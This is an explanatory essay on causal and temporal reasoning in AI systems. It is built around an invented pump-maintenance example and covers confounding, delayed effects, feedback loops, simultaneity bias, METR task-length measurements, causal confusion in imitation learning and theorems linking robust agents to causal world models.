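# Causal and Temporal Reasoning in AI Systems, and Their Fitness for Decisions with Long-Term Consequences

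## What causality, simultaneity and a long horizon mean for an AI system

Causal reasoning is working out what brings about what. Temporal reasoning is working out the order of events, how long they last and how long their effects take to appear. An AI system needs both when it makes decisions with delayed results.

Suppose a water utility lets an AI system manage its maintenance budget. The utility has 200 pumps, a yearly service costs $400 per pump, and the system proposes cancelling this year's services. (All the figures are invented.) The utility saves $80,000 at once, and for three months nothing else changes. In the fourth month, worn seals and bearings begin to fail, and each breakdown costs $4,000. The proposal's merit depends on how many breakdowns the services would have prevented, but the utility has to choose before any of them happen. It must also decide whether to leave this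 sort of choice to the system at all. To do that, it needs to find out whether the system can tell a cause from a coincidence in the utility's records, and whether it gives weight to costs that fall due next winter.

The delay, meaning the time between an action and its effect, is at least three months in this case. The horizon is how far ahead we count effects when judging a decision. Cancelling services looks like pure gain over a three-month horizon, but a one-year horizon also includes the breakdowns. There is also a feedback loop, a chain of effects that returns to the variable where it began. Breakdowns take up the repair crews' hours, so the crews skip more services, which causes more breakdowns.

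### Language models, reinforcement learning and agents

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions.

In reinforcement learning, a program takes actions and receives numerical rewards, and the training procedure makes the actions that preceded high rewards more likely. When a reward comes long after an action, there is a problem of credit assignment, which means determining which earlier actions contributed to the later result. Developers also commonly set a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step it lies in the future. Many current language models are trained with reinforcement learning after their training on text.

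An agent is a system that acts repeatedly, observing the result of each action before it picks the next. The word now mostly refers to a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or the utility's scheduling software. A system's world model is whatever in it predicts how the world will respond to its actions. This can be a simulator that engineers wrote or something implicit in a trained network. Some agents use their world model for lookahead, which means simulating the consequences of possible actions before choosing one. The utility can also give its agent a guardrail, which is a fixed limit enforced outside the system, such as a cap on how many services the agent may cancel in a month.

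### Seeing, doing and imagining

Suppose the system starts from last year's records. Crews serviced 100 of the pumps, and 25 of those broke down within the year. They left the other 100 alone, and 20 of those broke down. Based on those numbers, service looks useless or slightly harmful, and cancelling it appears to have no downside.

The records mislead because the crews did not pick pumps at random. They favoured the ones that run day and night.

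| | Serviced | Not serviced |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy duty (100 pumps) | 24 of 80 broke down (30%) | 12 of 20 broke down (60%) |
| Light duty (100 pumps) | 1 of 20 broke down (5%) | 8 of 80 broke down (10%) |
| All pumps | 25 of 100 broke down (25%) | 20 of 100 broke down (20%) |

Service halves the risk in both groups. Duty is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables move together even if neither affects the other. A causal graph shows this in a diagram where an arrow from A to B means that changing A would change B. Here the arrows run from duty to service, from duty to breakdown, and from service to breakdown. They come from a maintenance engineer who knows how crews choose their jobs, not from the table.

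The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers what we can learn about one variable by observing another, without intervening. For example, we might observe that 25% of serviced pumps break down, which is adequate for predicting which pumps will fail.

Doing covers interventions, in which someone sets a variable from outside instead of observing the value it happens to take. If the utility orders a service for every pump, duty no longer influences which pumps get one. The calculation therefore weights each duty group by its share of all the pumps, not by its share of the serviced ones. In Pearl's notation, where "do" marks the intervention:

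P(breakdown | do(service)) = 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%

P(breakdown | do(no service)) = 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%

Across 200 pumps, that means 35 breakdowns with service and 70 without. Cancelling service saves $80,000, but the 35 extra breakdowns cost $4,000 each, or $140,000 in total. This result holds only if duty is the sole confounder. If crews were also more likely to service pumps that already sounded rough, even the corrected figures would understate how many breakdowns service prevents.

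Imagining covers counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened in a given case had something been different. Suppose one heavy-duty pump went without a service and failed in March. Even a perfect experiment only partly settles whether a service would have prevented the failure. Among 100 such pumps, 60 fail without service and 30 fail with it. If service never causes a failure, those 30 would all have failed without it too, and the chance that a service would have saved the March pump is one half. But a mechanic sometimes fits a seal badly, so some of the 30 may have failed only because they were serviced, and the chance could then be anywhere from one half to one. A human engineer with the same data could not narrow that range either. This hardly matters for next year's budget, which is a question about doing. It matters when someone has to assign blame for the March failure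 or draw a lesson from it.

### Four meanings of "at the same time"

So far, the example has had one decision maker and a clear order of events. In practice, many events happen at once, and people use "simultaneous" for situations that have little in common.

If two depots share a stock list, one might assign the last seal kit to a job at 10:02 and the other might assign the same kit at 10:03, before any message has passed between them. The first assignment is earlier by the clock, but it could not have influenced the second. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, gave the definition that computer scientists use for such cases. Event a happened before event b if both occur in the same process and a comes earlier, if a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt, or if a chain of such steps leads from a to b. Two events are concurrent if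 neither happened before the other, so neither can affect the other. The result is a partial ordering, in which only some pairs of events have an order.

"Happened before" in this sense means only that one event could have influenced another. The first job of the day at a depot happened before the last one but may have had no effect on it. Lamport also gave a method for putting all the events in a single order, using counters called logical clocks. That order can settle who gets the seal kit, but for concurrent events it carries no causal information. A system that learns from such a log could easily mistake the order of concurrent events for evidence of causation.

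In special relativity, observers moving relative to each other can disagree about whether two distant events were simultaneous, but they all agree that a cause came before its effect.

Mutual influence within one time step is nearly the opposite of concurrency, because here each variable does affect the other. Pumps A and B push water into the same main. When A speeds up, the pressure in the main rises and B's flow drops; the drop at B eases the pressure, and A's flow rises a little further. All this settles within seconds, while the utility logs the flows once an hour. Write a and b for the changes in the two flows and u for a push to pump A from outside:

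a = u − 0.5b

b = −0.5a

After a push of 3 units, the system settles at a = 4 and b = −2. The hourly log records only the settled values, not the order of the changes, and an ordinary regression of one flow on the other mixes the two directions of influence. Logging every second would show the loop as a sequence of small steps, each with a cause and a later effect.

Simultaneity has another meaning in game theory, where moves are simultaneous if each party chooses without knowing the others' choices. Suppose two neighbouring utilities both postpone servicing their pumps until spring, and both rely on the region's only contractor. Their moves are simultaneous even if the managers decided weeks apart, because neither knew the other's choice. Either plan would have worked alone, but together they delay servicing for half the pumps. An agent will miss this conflict if it predicts the result of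 its own action while assuming that everyone else's behaviour stays the same. The conflict is also more likely if both utilities use the same model.

The world can also change while an agent is computing. Unlike the position in an untimed chess game, the pressure in a burst water main keeps changing while the agent decides what to do. If the agent reads the pressure and then takes 90 seconds to choose a valve setting, its choice is based on a reading that is 90 seconds old. Computing for longer can improve the choice, but it also makes the reading more out of date, so how long the agent should compute depends on how fast the pipe drains.

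### Task length and the delay of effects

The most widely quoted figures on AI and time come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They measure task length, which is how long a task would take a skilled person, not how far ahead a system can plan. METR calls this quantity a "time horizon", which makes the two easier to confuse.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals to do a range of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they need. Agents then attempt each task six times. A fitted curve gives the chance p that an agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time t:

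p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the agent's task length, at which p is one half.

The first four rows below come from January, when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) took the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 from METR's site in April. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest round of evaluations of public models on 20 November. The result for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which credits the news site The Information.

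| Model | Task length at even odds of success | Confidence interval | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | METR |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5 to 66 h | Lee |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | none given | Faisal |

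The length of tasks that AI systems can complete is growing very fast. METR found that it doubled every 131 days among models released since 2023, and Faisal puts the current doubling time at 3.6 months. The individual task lengths are much less certain than the trend. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a re-analysis by the pseudonymous forum author ErnestScribbler (2026), found that the doubling time changes by less than 10% however one treats the human times, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold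 increases.

Even exact values would reveal little about delayed effects, because task length measures a person's working hours, not the time until an effect arrives. A manager could cancel 200 pump services in two minutes, with effects that run for a year. A week of programming may have no significant effects after the last test passes. Forecasts of the trend have the same limitation. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced METR's method, extrapolated that systems would reach a task length of one month, or 167 working hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A system whose task length is now one working week and doubles every 3.6 months would get there in under eight months. It could then do a month's work, but its users would know no more than before about the effects of that work a month later.

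The scoring also stops early, because a computer checks the result when the agent finishes. A program that passes and then corrupts a database in its third month of use counts as a success. The tasks also contain little of what makes late effects dangerous. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences from real work: no task involves other autonomous agents, few require the agent to conserve a scarce resource, and very few punish mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers, but these points don't require so harsh a conclusion. METR's typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems. This is a closed-loop test, meaning that the agent's actions change the situations it meets later, though here those effects appear within hours. An agent that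 could not follow the consequences of its own edits would fail it.

Results also vary with the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed 46% of in-house research tasks of two to four hours unaided, and 35% of those of four to eight hours. By type, the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Pump maintenance is further from METR's tasks than either of these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm. Pump maintenance is one of these harder cases, because the utility would wait most of a year to learn whether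 cancelling the services had been a mistake.

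## Mapping a decision's delays and feedback loops

Even so, the utility can work out in advance what cancelling the services would affect, and how soon. It needs this map before it judges any AI system's proposal, because without it nobody at the utility would notice if the system had left out an effect.

### From outcomes to loops

It is best to begin with the outcomes that matter and work backwards. For the pumps, these are spending and households without water. A maintenance engineer asks what would change each outcome, then what would change that, until she reaches something the system controls. Each answer becomes an arrow in the causal graph. She then writes on every arrow how strong the effect is and how long it takes, giving a range where nobody knows the exact delay. With invented figures, as before, the map looks like this:

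| Arrow | Strength | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Services → spending | each service costs $400 | same month |
| Services → breakdowns | each service prevents 0.175 breakdowns on average | 3 to 12 months |
| Breakdowns → spending | each breakdown costs $4,000 | same month |
| Breakdowns → households without water | each breakdown cuts off 50 homes | hours |
| Breakdowns → services | each repair takes as much crew time as five services | 1 month |

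One cycle of the feedback loop between services and breakdowns takes at least four months. The loop is reinforcing, which means that a change leads to more change in the same direction. In a balancing loop, a change leads to change in the opposite direction. *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (2020) finds both kinds in consumer lending. Borrowers who repay get better credit scores and so more loans to repay, while those who default get worse scores, which cut them off from new loans and so from further defaults.

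The strength of each link matters as much as its direction. One cancelled service causes 0.175 extra breakdowns on average, and each breakdown displaces five more services if the crews have no spare hours. Each missed service therefore causes 0.875 more, for a total of 1 / (1 − 0.875) = 8 missed services, including the first. If a repair took as long as six services, each missed service would cause 1.05 more, and the backlog would grow until the crews did nothing but repairs. The earlier estimate of $140,000 in extra breakdown costs left out this feedback. It counted only the first 35 breakdowns, which would displace 175 services and lead to about 31 more breakdowns.

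The horizon should therefore be longer than the longest delay on any arrow and long enough for each feedback loop to run at least once, which here means 13 months. The same delays help determine how long the utility should monitor the results if it hands over the decision.

### Unrolling the loops over time

The method that gave the effect of a service in the pump example works forward from causes to effects, so it needs a graph without circles. The engineer can get one by giving every variable a date:

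services (January) → breakdowns (April) → services (May) → breakdowns (August)

This is called unrolling. It works because causes come before their effects, so two variables can form a circle only if at least one of them covers several points in time, as Reisach, Weichwald and colleagues explain in *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs* (2025). In their example, caffeine and sleep affect each other when averaged over a long period. With dates attached, poor sleep leads to more caffeine, which affects later sleep, so the variables no longer form a circle.

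Dating the variables also exposes confounders. Winter breakdowns take crews away from spring services, and a pump that failed in winter may be more likely to fail again in summer. Any estimate of how spring services affect summer breakdowns must therefore adjust for winter breakdowns.

*Physics-constrained differentiable causal discovery of constitutive mechanisms through boundary value problems* (2026), which models how stress and damage in a material affect each other, requires every loop to include at least one arrow from one time step to a later one. The time step must be short enough to meet this requirement. Monthly steps are short enough for the service loop. The two pumps that share a main settle within seconds, so their loop needs steps of a second or less.

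Very short steps can make a forecast less accurate, because many methods feed each step's error into the next, and a one-year forecast takes 365 daily steps but only 12 monthly ones. *The Granularity Paradox* (Moreira, 2026) compared ten forecasting methods on 13 years of Portuguese public contracts for IT services. With daily steps, Holt-Winters, a standard statistical method, missed the total by 426%. But linear regression missed by 16 to 17% at every step length, and one neural network did best with daily steps, missing by about 4%, although that figure comes from a single random seed. The effect of short steps depends on the method, so the utility should test its own simulator at several step lengths.

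The engineer should keep the dated version of the map even after drawing a simpler one. *Time-dependent mediators in survival analysis* (2023) defines the reverse operation, rolling, which draws an arrow from A to B if A at any time affects B at a later time. Different dated graphs can roll up into the same loop, so the loop alone doesn't show whether one trip around it takes a day or a year.

### What coarse records hide

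The delays on the map come from records, which also have a time step. Suppose a heavy load on Monday makes a pump vibrate on Tuesday, and the vibration sets off an alarm on Wednesday. If the utility reads its sensors only on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, the load appears to cause the alarm directly, and nobody learns that a better mounting would prevent the alarm. *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series with Proxy Variables* (2023) treats such unrecorded steps as hidden variables that add false arrows to the graph. Its partial remedy is to use a variable's next recorded value as a proxy for the hidden one, which usually influences it. Under the paper's assumptions, these proxies are enough to recover the whole structure.

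Adding up fine-grained data can make a one-way influence look like a feedback loop, according to a 1976 result by Tiao and Wei that Moreira cites. Suppose that each day's load causes leaks the next day, and that leaks never affect the load. Leaks caused by the load on 31 March then count toward April's total. If March had a high load but few leaks, much of the load probably came at the end of the month, and a heavy load at the end of March tends to continue into April. March's low leak count therefore helps to predict a high load in April, and an analyst with only monthly totals might draw an arrow from leaks to load.

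Averaging over time can also make two separate effects look like a causal chain. In an example from Reisach and colleagues, aspirin cures a headache at hour 2, and a different headache at hour 8 keeps someone away from work at hour 10. If a researcher averages the two headaches into one variable, aspirin affects that variable and the variable affects absence, which wrongly suggests that taking the aspirin reduces absence.

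With enough averaging, all effects seem instantaneous. *On the Three Demons in Causality in Finance* (2024) notes that when the underlying process is linear, methods designed for same-instant data can still recover the delayed relations.

Records can also be frequent enough but cover too short a period, or the method may not look back far enough. In *Rethinking Chronological Causal Discovery with Signal Processing*, Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) simulated one signal that affected another about 50 steps later. Tests based on Granger causality, which check whether the past of one series helps to predict another, could not reliably find the effect when they looked back fewer than 50 steps. A test that looked back only five steps did best when the researchers thinned the data enough to bring the delay within those five steps. But they could choose the right amount of thinning only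 because they already knew the delay. In daily pump records, a four-month delay is about 120 steps, so a system that examines only the last 30 days will find no effect from services.

### Ordering with a two-week delay

Even with a correct map, a decision maker can err by forgetting actions that have not yet taken effect. The utility's depot aims to keep 12 seal kits in stock, and kits arrive two weeks after the depot orders them. Pumps have been using 4 kits a week, and the depot has been ordering 4 a week. In week 1, use rises to 8 a week and stays there.

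Suppose that each week an agent orders that week's demand plus the stock shortfall, which is 12 minus the current stock. When stock is above 12, the shortfall is negative, so the agent orders less than that week's demand.

| Week | Kits arriving | Stock after use | Shortfall | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 12 + 4 − 8 = 8 | 4 | 8 + 4 = 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 + 4 − 8 = 4 | 8 | 8 + 8 = 16 |
| 3 | 12 | 4 + 12 − 8 = 8 | 4 | 8 + 4 = 12 |
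| 4 | 16 | 8 + 16 − 8 = 16 | −4 | 8 − 4 = 4 |
| 5 | 12 | 16 + 12 − 8 = 20 | −8 | 8 − 8 = 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 20 + 4 − 8 = 16 | −4 | 8 − 4 = 4 |
| 7 | 0 | 16 + 0 − 8 = 8 | 4 | 8 + 4 = 12 |

Week 7 has the same stock and order as week 1, so the cycle repeats every six weeks indefinitely, although demand has been constant since the first week. In week 2, the agent orders extra kits for a shortfall that its week 1 order already partly covers.

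The algebra shows why the swings neither fade nor grow. Let x be the stock minus 12. The kits that arrive each week exceed demand by the shortfall of two weeks earlier, so

x(t) = x(t − 1) − x(t − 2)

Applying this three times gives x(t + 3) = −x(t), so every deviation returns with the opposite sign after three weeks and with its original sign after six. The outcome depends on the length of the delay. If kits arrived after one week, the same rule would bring stock back to 12 in week 2. If they took three weeks, stock would peak at 32 in the first cycle and at 40 in the next, and in week 13 the depot would be four kits short.

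Suppose the agent also counts the kits on order. When it places an order, one earlier order is still on its way, and in a steady state that order should be for 8 kits, one week's demand. The agent therefore adds 8 minus the number of kits already on order.

| Week | Kits arriving | Stock after use | Shortfall | Already on order | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 12 + 4 − 8 = 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 + 4 + (8 − 4) = 16 |
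| 2 | 4 | 8 + 4 − 8 = 4 | 8 | 16 | 8 + 8 + (8 − 16) = 8 |
| 3 | 16 | 4 + 16 − 8 = 12 | 0 | 8 | 8 + 0 + (8 − 8) = 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 + 8 − 8 = 12 | 0 | 8 | 8 + 0 + (8 − 8) = 8 |

Stock returns to 12 in week 3 and stays there. It falls to 4 in week 2 under both rules because nothing ordered in week 1 can arrive before week 3. No decision maker could avoid that dip without knowing beforehand that demand would rise, but the endless cycle results from the rule itself.

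Someone who checked only six-week totals would miss the cycle, because the depot both orders and uses 48 kits in that time. Real supply chains have similar swings. Sterman (2015) notes in *Booms, Busts, and Beer* that factory production often fluctuates more than consumer purchases, a pattern that people also produce in a classroom exercise called the Beer Game.

### Police and crime: influence in both directions

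Unrolling fails when both directions of a loop fit inside one recorded step. Suppose a city records crime and police numbers once a year. More police reduce crime, but more crime leads the city to hire more police, and both happen within the year. Let c and p be the departures of crime and police from their usual levels, and let u and v be independent outside shocks, such as a new drug market or a budget cut:

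c = a·p + u

p = b·c + v

Here a = −0.5, so one extra unit of police lowers crime by half a unit, and b = 1, so police numbers rise one for one with crime. Putting each equation into the other gives

c = (u + a·v) / (1 − ab)

p = (b·u + v) / (1 − ab)

An analyst who regresses crime on police fits a straight line whose slope is the covariance of c and p divided by the variance of p. If both shocks have variance s², then

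cov(c, p) = (a + b)·s² / (1 − ab)²

var(p) = (1 + b²)·s² / (1 − ab)²

slope = (a + b) / (1 + b²) = (−0.5 + 1) / (1 + 1) = +0.25

The true effect is −0.5, so the regression's estimate of +0.25 has the wrong sign. Economists call this error simultaneity bias. An AI system that learned the pattern could predict crime from police numbers quite well and still recommend dismissing officers to reduce crime. More data of the same kind would only narrow the estimate around +0.25. If the shocks to crime had half the variance of the shocks to police, the slope would be exactly zero, and police would seem to have no effect.

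An experiment solves the problem by removing the arrow from crime to police numbers. If the city sets police numbers at random, the slope of crime on police is the true effect, −0.5.

When nobody can run an experiment, an analyst may be able to use an instrument, which is something that changes police numbers but has no other connection with crime. Suppose an election pushes police hiring up by 3 units. From the equations above, with 1 − ab = 1.5, police numbers rise by 3 / 1.5 = 2 and crime changes by −0.5 × 3 / 1.5 = −1. Dividing −1 by 2 gives the true effect of police numbers on crime, −0.5. Police numbers rise by only 2 because crime falls and the city then hires less. A planner also needs to know about that response, because a unit of extra hiring lowers crime by only a third of a unit if the city keeps reacting to crime.

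Levitt (1997), in *Using Electoral Cycles in Police Hiring to Estimate the Effect of Police on Crime*, used real elections in this way. In his sample of 59 large US cities, police forces grew by about 2% in election years and hardly at all in other years. The method assumes that elections affect crime only through police numbers, so it would fail if mayors also changed other crime policies before a vote. It can also be very imprecise. Levitt estimated that 1% more police meant 3.05% fewer murders, with a margin of error of 4.06 points either way, so even the direction of the effect was uncertain.

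Chalfin and McCrary (2013) argue in *The Effect of Police on Crime* that errors in the police counts may be a bigger flaw in this research than simultaneity. After correcting for these errors, they estimate that a 10% increase in police reduces crime by about 5%, with crimes weighted by their cost to society.

The utility is in an easier position than a city because it can run an experiment. It could skip the service on 50 pumps chosen at random, which would save $20,000 and cause about nine extra breakdowns costing $35,000. But the answer could take up to a year, because the effect of skipping the service can take that long to appear.

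### Whether anyone could predict the late effect

Some late effects are unpredictable for any decision maker, however good its causal map. Weather is the best-studied case, because small errors in measuring today's atmosphere grow until the forecast is useless. If the starting error is e and it doubles every d days, the error after t days is e × 2^(t/d). The forecast remains useful until the error reaches some limit L, which happens after

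T = d × log₂(L / e)

Measuring ten times more accurately divides e by 10 and extends the forecast by d × log₂(10), or about 3.3 doubling times. If errors double every five days, that is about 17 more days. Adding another 17 days would require measurements a hundred times more accurate than today's.

The five-day figure comes from early computer models of the atmosphere, and the real gain is probably much smaller. Zhang and colleagues (*What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?*, 2019) ran two detailed global models and found that tenfold better starting data would extend useful forecasts, now around ten days, by at most five days, which corresponds to an error-doubling time of 1.5 days. Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the methods behind this result, and the team defended it in a reply (2020).

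One reason for the smaller gain is that errors grow at different speeds on different scales. Granero Belinchon, Bourgoin and Dubrulle (2026) point out in *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* that errors in structures the size of a thunderstorm double within minutes and spread to larger scales. They searched wind-tunnel data for moments with nearly identical air flow and tracked how the flows diverged. At first, the later error depended on how closely the two moments had matched, but after long enough, a closer initial match made no difference.

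AI has reopened the question of where the limit lies. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, repeatedly adjusted the starting data for past forecasts by GraphCast, an AI weather model, to bring each forecast closer to what had happened. This cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and in a smaller set of longer runs, forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days. But the adjustment required knowing the outcome. When the researchers gave the adjusted data to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21%.

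Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, then left the starting data alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, and got similar improvements. A better fit to the past is therefore not enough to tell whether the measurements or the model had been wrong. The utility should be equally careful with a simulator tuned until it reproduces last winter's failures.

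A common way to test predictability is to run a model several times from almost identical starting points and measure how far the runs drift apart. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that this test can be misleading for AI weather models. The tiniest differences grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two in physics-based models, but slowly in most AI models. The paper traces this to coarse training data, which leave out small, fast processes. The version of Pangu-Weather that advances 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days but lacked the rapid growth. The version that advances one hour at a time came much closer to realistic growth, but its forecasts were useful for only 2 days. Coarse data can therefore improve a forecast while making the world look more predictable than it is. If an agent learned its world model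 from weekly averages, close agreement among its simulations would be weak evidence that they are right.

The solution is often to predict a different quantity. Nobody can say in January which pump will fail on a given day in August, but the utility doesn't need to know that to set its budget. If the 200 pumps fail independently, the yearly number of breakdowns will almost always be between 59 and 81 without services and between 25 and 45 with them. These ranges don't overlap, so the late effect is predictable enough for this decision. A drought that overloaded all the pumps at once would widen both ranges, because the failures would no longer be independent.

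## What a learning system can learn about causes from its training

The engineer drew her map from what she knew about pumps and crews. An AI system has to get that knowledge from its training, which consists largely of predicting the next word in a text or what an expert did next. It can predict well without learning the right causes, because it can use anything that reliably accompanies the correct answer in the training data. If it has learned the wrong causes, the error may stay hidden until the system starts to act.

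### Braking because the brake light is on

In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert's recorded decisions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two identical networks that learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. Network A receives images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Network B receives images of only the road. Both copy the recorded driving well, but only B can drive, because A has learned to brake when the light is on. Researchers call this error causal confusion.

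A test could miss the error. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and five hazards, and the driver brakes for 20 frames at each. The light comes on one frame after braking starts and goes out one frame after it stops. The rule "brake if the light is on" then differs from the driver in two frames per hazard, or 10 in all, so it is 99% accurate. But a car that follows this rule will never brake, because the light comes on only after someone has braked.

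The rule of braking when the brake light is on works on the recording because the driver's earlier actions set the light, but it can fail once the network drives and its own actions set the light. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the road hazard as a hidden confounder that both makes the driver brake and turns on the light. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) calls this error the latching problem because the imitator latches onto its own past actions.

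The utility's logs could mislead a system in the same way. Suppose a planner hears that a pump sounds rough and books a visit every month until it runs quietly. The log records the bookings but not the sound. A system that imitates the planner could learn to book a visit for any pump that had one last month, and would then ignore a pump that has just begun to fail.

De Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the program's input in several standard control tasks, including three Atari games. The programs then needed many more demonstrations to reach the same score, or never reached it, even though the extra information should have been harmless. In Pong, the program with the extra information predicted the expert's moves better than the program without it, but played worse.

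They also cite Wang and colleagues' results from a realistic driving simulator. A model that was given the car's past path predicted held-out driving better than one that wasn't, with a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99 (lower is better). But it drove only about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, although the collision counts varied widely.

Hiding the past from the system is a poor remedy when effects are delayed. The depot's stock settled only after the ordering rule counted kits already on order, which requires a record of past orders. de Haan and colleagues instead trained one network to act on any subset of its inputs, treating each subset as a hypothesis about what causes the expert's actions. Ten inputs give 2^10 = 1,024 hypotheses. To choose among them, they gathered information that the original recordings lack, either by letting the network act and measuring its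 reward or by asking the expert what to do in selected situations.

Causal confusion also affects systems that learn from human judgements. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study in which programs learned a reward from people's comparisons of robot behaviour. In all three robot tasks, the learned reward relied on the wrong features, even after many comparisons. Developers use similar comparisons to train language models, but the study did not test such models.

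### Why a robust agent must have a causal model

Network A fails because its rule works only while someone else is driving. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that a system that keeps performing well when its environment changes must have learned an approximate causal model.

Their theorem concerns an agent that makes a single decision. Each variable in the environment depends on its direct causes with fixed probabilities, and the agent's benefit depends on the environment and on its decision. The two main assumptions are that the decision does not affect the environmental variables that determine the benefit, and that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves. Someone intervenes on the environment, for example by fixing a variable's value or by choosing at random between several such changes, and tells the agent what the intervention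 was. The agent's regret is the expected benefit it loses compared with the best possible policy.

In almost all environments, if the agent has zero regret after every such intervention on any variable, its choices are enough to identify the whole causal graph upstream of the benefit, including the probabilities. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as when a variable changes how widely an outcome varies but never its average.

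To illustrate the proof with the pump records, suppose an agent decides whether to keep a repair crew on standby for one pump. Standby costs $400 and saves $2,000 if the pump breaks down, so it pays when the chance of a breakdown exceeds 20%. An examiner sees only the agent's choices and wants to find the chance of a breakdown.

The examiner tells the agent that this is a heavy-duty pump and that nobody will service it. The chance of a breakdown is 60%, so the agent chooses standby. The examiner then introduces a lottery. With probability q the situation stays as described, and otherwise an engineer makes a breakdown impossible, so the chance of a breakdown becomes q × 60%. As the examiner lowers q, the agent gives up standby when this chance reaches 20%, at q = 1/3. The examiner then recovers the 60% by dividing 20% by 1/3.

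If the pump is serviced, the agent switches at q = 2/3, which gives 30%. The difference shows that there is an arrow from service to breakdown. For light-duty pumps, where standby isn't worthwhile to begin with, the lottery has to include a guaranteed breakdown instead.

Next, the examiner fixes only the pump's duty and lets the crews decide about the service. For heavy duty, the agent switches at q = 5/9, so the chance of a breakdown is 36%. Since that chance is 30% with service and 60% without, the crews must service 80% of heavy-duty pumps. The same method gives 20% for light-duty pumps, which shows that duty influences service. The examiner has learned the crews' habits from an agent that decides only about standby. The general proof repeats this step for causes of causes until it has covered everything upstream. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*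 also sets out this intuition.

Real agents have some regret. If this agent's regret can be as high as $20 per decision, it could switch anywhere between q = 0.317 and q = 0.35, and the examiner could only narrow the 60% figure to between 57% and 63%. Richens and Everitt prove that when regret is small, the error grows in proportion to it, and that weak causal links may be impossible to recover. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to keep regret low.

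If the training data fit two different causal graphs equally well, no training method can guarantee a robust agent from those data alone. An experiment or a reliable assumption about the causes could help, but more computing power or a larger network would not.

The assumption that the decision does not affect the environment holds for the standby crew but not for the utility's main decision, because cancelling services causes breakdowns. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change their environment.

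### Goal depth and the accuracy of a world model

An agent may also face new goals in an environment that stays the same. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to reach many different goals must have learned how its actions change the environment. They assume that the agent sees the full state of a finite environment with fixed rules and can get from any state to any other.

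A goal's depth n is the number of subgoals that the agent must achieve in sequence. The agent must reach every goal up to that depth with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another. The agent's choices then determine an estimate of P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof uses goals that offer a choice between two bets. Suppose restarting a tripped pump works 30% of the time. The agent must try to restart it on 50 separate occasions, and its first action commits it to a bet that either at most r restarts will work or more than r will. An optimal agent bets on "more than r" when r is below 15, the median number of successes, and on "at most r" otherwise. Dividing this switching point by 50 gives the 30% success rate. The goal has depth 101 because each restart involves two subgoals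 and the first action adds one.

For δ = 0.1, the formula gives these maximum errors, in percentage points:

| Goal depth | Event with a true chance of 30% | Event with a true chance of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 21.6 | 4.7 |
| 101 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| 1,001 | 2.2 | 0.5 |

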